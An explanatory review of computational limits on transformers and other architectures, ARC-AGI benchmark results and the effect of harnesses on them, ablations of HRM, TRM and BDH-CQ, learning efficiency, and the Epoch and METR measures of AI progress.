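| Written steps | Steps for *n* = 1,000 | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log *n* | 10 | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log *n* |
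| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass, including the five-object swaps |
| Proportional to *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any power of *n* | No single figure | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer with no limit on its chain-of-thought steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The long chains needed for this full power may require too much computation, since every step is another pass through the model. A short chain adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

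These proofs use idealized attention and slightly modified layers, but experiments support the main point. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose permutations, square a number repeatedly and evaluate circuits. Models that wrote out intermediate steps needed only a few layers, while those that didn't needed many layers or failed altogether. On modular addition, which can be done in parallel, shallow models can succeed without writing out steps.

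### Recurrent networks with and without the limit

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that the common state-space models S4 and Mamba stay within TC⁰, even though they are recurrent and update a memory at every token. S4 multiplies its memory by the same matrix at each step, and Mamba multiplies each entry of its memory by a separate number. In both cases, a constant-depth threshold circuit can calculate the combined effect of thousands of updates. This same property lets the models train in parallel.

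An LSTM is different because it passes its previous output through a nonlinear function before each update, and no one knows a general way to combine a long series of such updates into a shorter computation. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that nonlinear recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, can solve problems that transformers and linear recurrent networks very probably cannot, including deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. In the paper's experiments, only the nonlinear networks learned to do this well.

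Nonlinear networks can compute more, but they are slower. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a computation of logarithmic depth takes roughly 16 to 20 sequential steps, while simulating a nonlinear network probably takes 256 to 400, even with unlimited processors. This fits the "parallelism tradeoff" that Merrill and Sabharwal proposed in 2022, a conjecture that any design as easy to parallelize as the transformer will have similar limits.

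Some newer linear networks get past the limit. Gated DeltaNet multiplies its memory by the matrix I − 2β · k kᵀ at each token. If β is 1 and the key *k* has 1/√2 as its first entry, −1/√2 as its third and zeros elsewhere, the matrix swaps the first and third entries of each row of the memory and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the factor of 2, the matrix can shrink or erase part of the memory but can't swap entries exactly. The update is still linear, and Merrill and colleagues estimate that DeltaNet and a similar design, RWKV-7, need only about three times the parallel running time of computations in the class NC¹ at these text lengths.

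DeltaNet still has poor recall because its memory has a fixed size. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) contrasts this weakness with attention's weakness at state tracking. Hybrids can avoid both weaknesses. In the Olmo Hybrid study, Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can track which entry to look up and then find it, and that, under standard conjectures, neither a pure transformer nor a pure Gated DeltaNet network can.

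Looping is another way past the barrier, but only if the number of passes grows with the input. The 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that a transformer can track swaps and decide whether points are connected by repeating a block of layers about log *n* times, which is far fewer rounds than writing out *n* steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites the broader result that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that written steps allow, with the same number of iterations. But a network that always loops twice, as the models in *SMELT* do, has a fixed depth, so the TC⁰ theorem still applies to it.

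### What networks learn

Even when suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. The largest early test of this was *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), by Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Regular problems, including the five-object swaps, need only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string of any length needs a stack, which gives access only to the last item stored. Adding binary numbers, as the study set up the task, needs a tape on which the machine can reach every entry.

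The group trained 20,910 models on short sequences from 15 such tasks, then tested them on longer ones. Only a model that had learned the procedure, rather than memorized patterns in the short sequences, would pass. Each model had to answer without writing intermediate steps. The group trained every network from 10 random starting points and reported the best result, because they wanted to know whether a design could learn the procedure at all.

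Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalize on tasks above the regular level. LSTMs could solve tasks that require counting, but only recurrent networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on harder ones. Some networks fitted the training data perfectly and still failed on longer sequences, even with much more data. Delétang and colleagues saw this as a possible hard limit on what scaling could achieve. But the models could not write out steps, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's reasoning models.

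Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal compared tasks of different theoretical difficulty more directly, using three sets of 60 operations that differed only in how the operations combine. One task was as hard as the five-object problem, and the other two were in TC⁰. A recurrent network with one layer learned all three tasks at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on the hard task, as the theory predicts. They also needed more layers for longer sequences on one of the easier tasks, so either they cannot express everything in TC⁰ or training has trouble finding the constant-depth solution.

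The most detailed test is StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It has four levels, which correspond to the ways a program can change a variable:

- setting it once;
- overwriting it with a new value;
- updating it from its own old value, as in x = x + 5;
- swapping it with another variable.

The first three levels are within TC⁰, but the last, tracking swaps, is not if the conjecture holds. The networks had 275 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, then tested on up to 64,000. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. They learned the easier levels at those lengths but did not generalize reliably beyond them, although in theory they can express a general solution to at least the first level. Gated DeltaNet generalized perfectly on the first three levels. On swaps,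 the version with the factor of 2 worked up to about 10 times the training length and then deteriorated, although in theory it can track sequences of swaps of any length.

The theoretical advantage disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. Asked to pick the final state from five options, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both did well on the first level, got about 90% on the second and did no better than chance on swaps. The hybrid can express a solution to the swaps, but it had not learned one in training. Results also depended heavily on wording. Small models that were nearly perfect on one format were near chance when the same problem was written as changes to spreadsheet cells.

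In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two when the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The TC⁰ theorem can't explain the failures on the third level, because an idealized transformer can solve those problems without writing out intermediate steps. A more ordinary explanation is that small errors accumulate when later updates don't erase them. A model that makes one mistake per 10,000 updates on average gets through 10,000 updates without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

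### Whether the ceiling is proved

The results listed in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on a personal blog, do not establish its claim that the transformer architecture "has a ceiling, and the ceiling is proved." One is a lower bound on how much computation attention needs for long texts. This bound depends on a conjecture and does not limit what transformers are able to do. Another is GPT-4's score of 59% on three-digit multiplication, which is a measurement of one old model.

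Two more results concern false statements. According to the essay, one applies to any calibrated language model (meaning its stated probabilities match how often it is right), and the other to every language model that a computer can run. A limit that every possible design shares can't make one design closer to superintelligence than another. The essay also cites a proof that alternatives to attention that need less computation must fail at some tasks, which favors the transformer.

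The TC⁰ theorem would be better support, because it concerns what an architecture can compute and separates some designs from others. But it applies to a deployed system only under several conditions, and current systems meet few of them.

The limit applies to a model that answers without intermediate steps or tools. Reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to track the swaps. A system that can run code could write a short program that replays every swap exactly, so the network's depth would matter only for writing the program.

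The theorem applies only when the input is long compared with the depth of the network, and it doesn't set a limit for any particular length. It also concerns exact solutions, so a network that fails on a few unusual inputs counts as failing even if it is right on nearly all others. Merrill and Sabharwal add that mathematicians have shown that approximate solutions to some problems are hard too.

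Of the theorem's conditions, precision is the one that deployed transformers clearly meet. They use 16 or 32 bits per number, or fewer, which is well within the theorem's limit. Defenders of the transformer therefore can't cite precision to argue that the theorem doesn't apply. But the theorem still doesn't establish a ceiling, because Li and colleagues showed that written steps add the missing power even at constant precision.

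The remaining limits on transformers mostly concern efficiency. A transformer has to write out long sequential calculations, which takes time and leaves room for mistakes, while another design might do the same work internally. This disadvantage may be large for some tasks. But with a polynomial number of written steps, a transformer can solve everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so a new architecture that runs on ordinary computers can't extend that range.

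### From a theorem to a forecast

A forecast based on such theorems could have been badly wrong about the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM can track the five objects through any number of swaps, which a transformer that answers immediately can't do. Judged only by this barrier, adopting the transformer was a step away from superintelligence. But the transformer gained more from additional compute, and its parallel training made it practical to use that compute. Transformers later gained the missing ability by writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal raised the possibility that the limits of parallel designs help them learn by ruling out solutions that would not generalize, though they had no evidence for this.

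A theorem can show that a new design removes a specific barrier. To show that the barrier mattered, researchers would have to find useful tasks on which complete systems that can write out steps and use tools fail because of it, and then show that the new design succeeds on them. StateBench took a first step by counting the steps in CRUXEval, a set of short Python programs, at which changing a variable could alter the final output. It used this measure because the harder kinds of state tracking depend on nearly every step. Many programs had very high counts and many had very low ones, so hard state tracking does seem to occur in ordinary code. StateBench leaves open how much it contributes to the differences between architectures in practice.

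## Unfamiliar puzzles, and which part of a system earns the score

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a complete system solves puzzles that are new to it. Scores rose quickly in 2025 and 2026, and developers have presented the results of two new architectures as evidence for their designs. A score alone can't show that the architecture is responsible, because it reflects the performance of the whole system. When researchers changed one part of a system and kept the rest the same, most of the difference in scores came from something other than the architecture.

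### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can "buy" it. With enough built-in chess knowledge or enough practice games, a program can reach almost any level at chess without becoming better at learning anything else. Chollet, then at Google, defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula gives each task the score

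value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and averages it over the ways training could go and over all the tasks in question.

The last three terms are fractions of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the part the system has before it starts. Experience is the part it gets from practice, counting only information that is relevant and new to it. Generalization difficulty is the part still missing from the simplest program that fits the training examples, even with the help of the system's initial knowledge.

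Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. System R starts with 100 of those bits and gets 200 from practice, so it has to work out the other 700. System S, whose developer trained it on thousands of similar tasks, starts with 800, gets 100 from practice and has to work out only 100. If both get the same score on the task, R's ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and S's is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. By this measure, R did 21 times better.

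Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet therefore designed a test to keep priors and experience low and roughly equal for everyone. The puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle has only a few examples.

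Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical objection that a test made of one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

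### From grids to games

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a public training puzzle. The grids below are invented but follow the same rule. An X is a filled cell, and the bar separates two panels.

```
             Input        Output
Example 1    X.. | .X.    ...
             .X. | XX.    .X.
             ..X | ...    ...

Example 2    XX. | X..    X..
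             ..X | ..X    ..X
             ... | XX.    ...

Test         .XX | ..X     ?
             X.. | XX.
             ..X | .X.
```

Example 1 fits more than one rule. The output might always mark the center, or it might mark the cells filled in both panels. Example 2 rules out the first rule and fits the second. In the test, the top right and middle left cells are filled in both panels, so the answer marks only those two. A solver must get the whole grid right and usually has two attempts.

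The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps. An average puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions each level takes:

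level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If it is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure, and later levels count more. Thinking does not count as an action, so a system can calculate for any length of time between moves.

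ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of these games does not mean that a typical person can finish every one. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

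### How fast the scores rose

ARC Prize uses semi-private puzzles to test commercial models and fully private ones for its competitions. Most scores in the table come from ARC Prize's papers, posts and leaderboard. ARC Prize (2024) reported the rise during that year's competition, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), a summary of a later post, gives the December 2025 results for commercial models. The 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the official score that OpenAI quotes.

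| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Competition winner, a search over hand-written operations | About 20% |
| Early 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Best competition entry | 33% |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best model on the leaderboard | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | NVARC, competition winner | 24% |
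| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement software | 54% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best model on the leaderboard | Above 90% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

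The table can't be read as a single trend because the competition entries ran under tight computing limits, while the commercial models ran on their developers' own machines. Even within one test, the costs of systems with similar accuracy can differ by a factor of more than a thousand, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

The early breakthrough by commercial models also did not require a new architecture, as far as outsiders know. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes it to test-time reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 introduced. Models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data.

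High scores on the first two tests may also reflect practice. ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which color. The model still used ARC's color code in its written reasoning, so its training probably included a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes. In Chollet's formula, such practice increases priors and lowers generalization difficulty, so a system could score above 90% while learning very inefficiently.

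ARC Prize responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-1 is now nearly saturated, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that produce the right grid have learned a rule they can reuse on closely related puzzles.

### One model with two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for the same model. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, it keeps only the notes the model chose to write in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and when the record gets too long, it replaces older material with a shorter version (compaction).

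| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

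Both harnesses use the same network, so the architecture can't explain any difference between their results. At low effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raises the score by 80 points. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly changes the score, and even with no extra reasoning the model scores 34 points higher than it does at maximum effort in the Standard harness. More effort also tends to reduce the total cost, presumably because better reasoning about a game lets the model finish it in fewer moves.

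The best Standard run cost about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from only its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

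A harness can also raise a score by supplying a strategy for a specific game. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize leaves such harnesses off its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote them.

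OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about the games and the company uses them in its ordinary products. They arguably make the comparison with people fairer, because no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every click. ARC Prize also has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it puts every company's models under the same conditions and the foundation believes that a future AGI should succeed with nothing but its own notes.

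The Standard harness passes only visible text from one move to the next, which is a drawback when comparing architectures. A recurrent network that had built up a useful memory of the game would lose whatever it had not written down, so a test that resets each system's internal state may hide the strength of a design with better memory.

When Astra was released, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had mistakenly made the same comparison. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still very large for a single generation, but it can't be credited to an architecture, because the size, data and post-training may all have changed too.

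Researchers also disagree about what holds weaker systems back. ARC Prize took the Duke result as clear evidence that models can perceive the grids well enough, because a model succeeded once it had the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. One game can't settle the disagreement, because other games may be harder to perceive. The paper also separates systems that play the hidden games offline, with one graphics processor and nine hours, from those that play the public games with commercial models and no time limit. Scores from the two settings aren't comparable.

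Small differences between harnesses also call for caution. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of harnesses, averages scores over the 25 public games, so a single game can shift the average by up to four points. The paper warns that a higher score for one harness does not establish a statistically significant difference.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. Its design, which Sapient says was inspired by the brain, combines a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles. The result attracted millions of views on social media, mostly because people credited the new architecture.

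ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested that explanation. The foundation first ran HRM on 100 semi-private puzzles, where the model scored 32% at $1.48 per puzzle. Some drop from the public score was normal, and the model was clearly not just overfitted to the public puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%.

The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

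The training procedure mattered much more. HRM produces a draft answer, decides whether to stop, and if not, runs the draft through the network again. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled it. Most of this benefit came from refining during training. When both were tested with a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

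This outer loop also worked with an ordinary transformer inside it, so its success doesn't support the claim for the hierarchical modules. The loop itself could still be considered part of the architecture, since it resembles the looped transformers that reuse a block of layers.

HRM was also unusual in that it trained on the examples from the test puzzles, with an identity code for each puzzle. At test time it received only the new input and the code, not the examples. This did not leak the answers, because the test outputs were not in the training data, but HRM could not attempt a puzzle whose code it had never seen. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's ability came from fitting the test puzzles' examples.

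Augmentation also mattered. The developers rotated, reflected and recolored each puzzle to make up to 1,000 versions, though 300 worked nearly as well and 30 came within 4 points of the score with 1,000. These variations build in the assumption that a rule still holds after a rotation or a change of color, which in Chollet's terms is a prior supplied by people.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), released later in 2025, replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly refines its answer. ARC Prize gave it first place in the 2025 paper awards and reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A smaller model without the two modules did better than HRM, which fits the ablation, although the models also differ in other ways.

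TRM's success raises the same question. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) noted that the original work left unclear how much of it came from architecture, from extra computation at test time or from information specific to each task. TRM, like HRM, learns an identity code for each puzzle. CompressARC, another prizewinner, trains on one puzzle at a time with no pretraining and solves about 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1. Very small networks can therefore solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by learning each one from scratch, but they haven't yet had similar success on ARC-AGI-2.

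### BDH-CQ

BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, avoids HRM's main limitation. It reads a new puzzle's examples one after another and updates a recurrent memory, much as an LSTM does, without changing its parameters or using identity codes. To solve the test grid, it runs a set of internal vectors through the same computation several times and writes out only the final answer. With 150 million parameters, it solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, or 29.5%, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 each.

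Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, said he had replicated the results. He added, in a statement quoted in Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, that Pathway "shows that model architecture, not just scale, can drive the next leap." An audit that Engdahl and colleagues call independent also reproduced the score, but the auditors are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's parameters. Reproducing the score confirms it but doesn't show that the architecture produced it. To support that claim, someone would have to put a transformer of the same size into Pathway's system and train it on the same puzzles, as ARC Prize did with HRM. Engdahl and colleagues instead compare BDH-CQ with systems on the public leaderboard, which differ in size, data and training. Outsiders can't easily run the transformer experiment because the exact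 update rules and the training recipe are proprietary.

The low cost is weak evidence about the design too. The closest comparison is with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting, which scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times BDH-CQ's cost. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the ratio fell to 11, though neither model had changed. BDH-CQ's figure is the cost of renting a graphics processor for 0.85 seconds, while Luna's is the price OpenAI charges its customers. Elsewhere, the paper gives a cost of about $0.0027 per puzzle for a run with the same score, nearly four times the headline figure.

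The two models also do different jobs. Luna is a general chatbot, while BDH-CQ was trained on a large collection of ARC-style puzzles, many generated by programs. BDH-CQ's cost per puzzle excludes that training, whereas HRM's $1.48 includes the training it does for the test.

The paper's most informative test used new puzzles that the group generated after training had finished. One family required sorting colored bars by height, with examples of two to four bars. BDH-CQ was nearly always right with up to five bars, but it was right on only 29 of 36 test grids with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate trial with eight bars, adding one eight-bar example raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 13 out of 24, though someone who had understood the rule would not need that example. In two other families, which involved extending a line to a boundary and copying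 a shape to several places, the model made no mistakes on puzzles beyond the range of its examples. The last family involved frames nested inside one another. Its examples had up to three levels, and the model was right on 29 of 36 test grids with five.

Results on ConceptARC, an older set of puzzles with three test grids each, support the same conclusion. BDH-CQ got all three grids right on 95 of 160 puzzles and one or two right on another 52. These partial successes suggest that it often finds something that works for particular grids without fully learning the rule.

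Engdahl and colleagues write that early experiments on models with 1 to 600 billion parameters show scaling laws like the transformer's. If so, the design might be competitive at large sizes, but it would have no obvious advantage in how loss falls with compute.

### How much data a person needs

Much of Chollet's argument concerns experience, and language models get far more of it than people do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour and about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 times as many as a person at 10 trillion and 500,000 times as many at 100 trillion. The essay suggests that AI has made little clear progress in learning more from the same amount of data and has improved mostly through more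 and better data. This fits the large share of pretraining gains that Patel and Han attributed to data.

If intelligence is efficiency in learning, this gap is a measure of how far today's designs are from human intelligence, and high test scores don't shrink it. Larger models need less data for the same loss, but apparently not enough to close it. The scaling law from the Olmo Hybrid study, in which the loss above the floor is a parameter term A/N^α plus a data term B/D^β, shows why. When a developer has divided compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term. Its data term could then be 1 + β/α times as large at the same loss, so it would need less data by a factor of

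(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the Chinchilla study's exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, this is about 8.5, close to the essay's figure of 10. With both exponents at 0.22, as in the Olmo Hybrid study, it is about 23. Either way, a gap of at least a couple of thousand remains. The calculation assumes that the law holds at sizes far larger than any tried so far, and that the design and training method stay the same.

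A new architecture could change those constants. Olmo Hybrid's best result was about a twofold saving in data, and making up a factor of 50,000 would take nearly sixteen such improvements in a row. A design that cut the data requirement a hundredfold would be much better evidence of a real advance than a few more points on a puzzle test.

The essay rejects the reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. The human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, too small to hold as many learned parameters as a frontier model, which takes up terabytes. (At two bits per letter, the genome is closer to 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens the point.) Chollet similarly says that evolution can pass on very little information, and only what stays stable over long periods. Evolution may instead have found good learning settings and goals, which take little space to store. That would explain why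 humans learn efficiently, but the gap between humans and AI would remain, and it would still be unclear whether AI developers need a new architecture or a new training method.

Another reply is that the count leaves out what people see and feel. Including the senses raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, by the essay's estimate. But people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this input and have the same general intelligence, so the quantity of sensory data can't be what matters most.

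The reuse of training is a better reason to doubt that the gap measures distance from superintelligence. A developer trains a model once and runs it in billions of sessions, whereas each person has to learn separately. A training set of 100 trillion tokens is as much as 500,000 adults have taken in, so if the developer runs more than 500,000 copies at once, there is less training data per copy than one adult has taken in. Good's and Bostrom's definitions also concern what a system can do, not how much data it needed, so an inefficient learner could meet them, provided that developers can obtain enough data in nearly every field.

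In the essay's view, waste is acceptable for common tasks, but many jobs involve problems very unlike anything in the training data. Scientific discovery presumably does too, and it requires a system to learn from little evidence after training.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but on these games it no longer does. Although Astra needed vastly more training data than a person does, it can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a person needs. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world because they are small, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

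## Indices and time horizons that combine many tests

No single test can track progress for long, because the best systems eventually get nearly everything right. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one scale. The best-known scales are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete. By both measures, leading systems improved quickly until at least late 2026. Both scales rate complete systems without adjusting for how much compute went into them, so they help show how close a system is to superintelligence but provide little evidence about its architecture.

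### How the Epoch index puts models on one scale

The ECI uses a formula that psychologists developed for human exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the difference between the model's ability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D)))

The slope *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes to a large table of results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough models take overlapping sets of tests.

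Imagine that model P took only an easy test and scored 73%, while model Q took only a hard test and scored 27%. A third model, R, took both and scored 62% on the easy test and 7.6% on the hard one. Let the slope be 0.1 for both tests. To find how far a model is above or below a test's difficulty, we take the logarithm of its odds of success and divide by the slope:

- R is about 5 points above the easy test and 25 points below the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points more difficult.
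- P is 10 points above the easy test.
- Q is 10 points below the hard test, which puts it 20 points above the easy one.

Q is therefore 10 points ahead of P, although its raw score is much lower.

This comparison of P and Q depends on R. If R's developer had trained it on questions from the easy test, and R would otherwise have scored only 50% on it, the real difference in difficulty would be 25 points and Q's lead would be 5. Leaked questions can distort the scores of models that never saw them. A large table of results reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if many developers train on the same kind of question.

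Saturation also affects the index. On a test with difficulty 130 and a slope of 0.1, a model with ability 180 should score 99.3% and one with ability 190 should score 99.8%. On a test of 200 questions, that ten-point lead in ability amounts to less than one extra correct answer. A few errors in the answer key would hide it, so Epoch has to keep adding harder tests.

Epoch set the size of a point on the index arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index has no reference score for the best human or for superintelligence, so it can show that one system is ahead of another but not how far either is from those levels.

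### The frontier from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch's published scores for four leading OpenAI models, which differ slightly between editions of its tables, show the general trend.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch later estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. By Epoch's figures, progress sped up in 2024 and then stayed fairly steady.

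OpenAI's own version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's scores rose at a similar average rate, about 16 points a year, between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rate is slightly above Epoch's trend, but the two rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap is weak evidence of a second acceleration.

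Much of the rise since 2024 probably comes from post-training. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but the gap between them on Anthropic's version of the index equals about a year of progress at the recent rate.

Any claim of acceleration also depends on treating every point on the scale as an equal amount of progress. Under the formula, each equal increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but this is only a convenient convention. A scale that stretched the upper end would rank the models in the same order but show more acceleration.

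### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest claim of a recent acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, that as of October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

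Much of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it.

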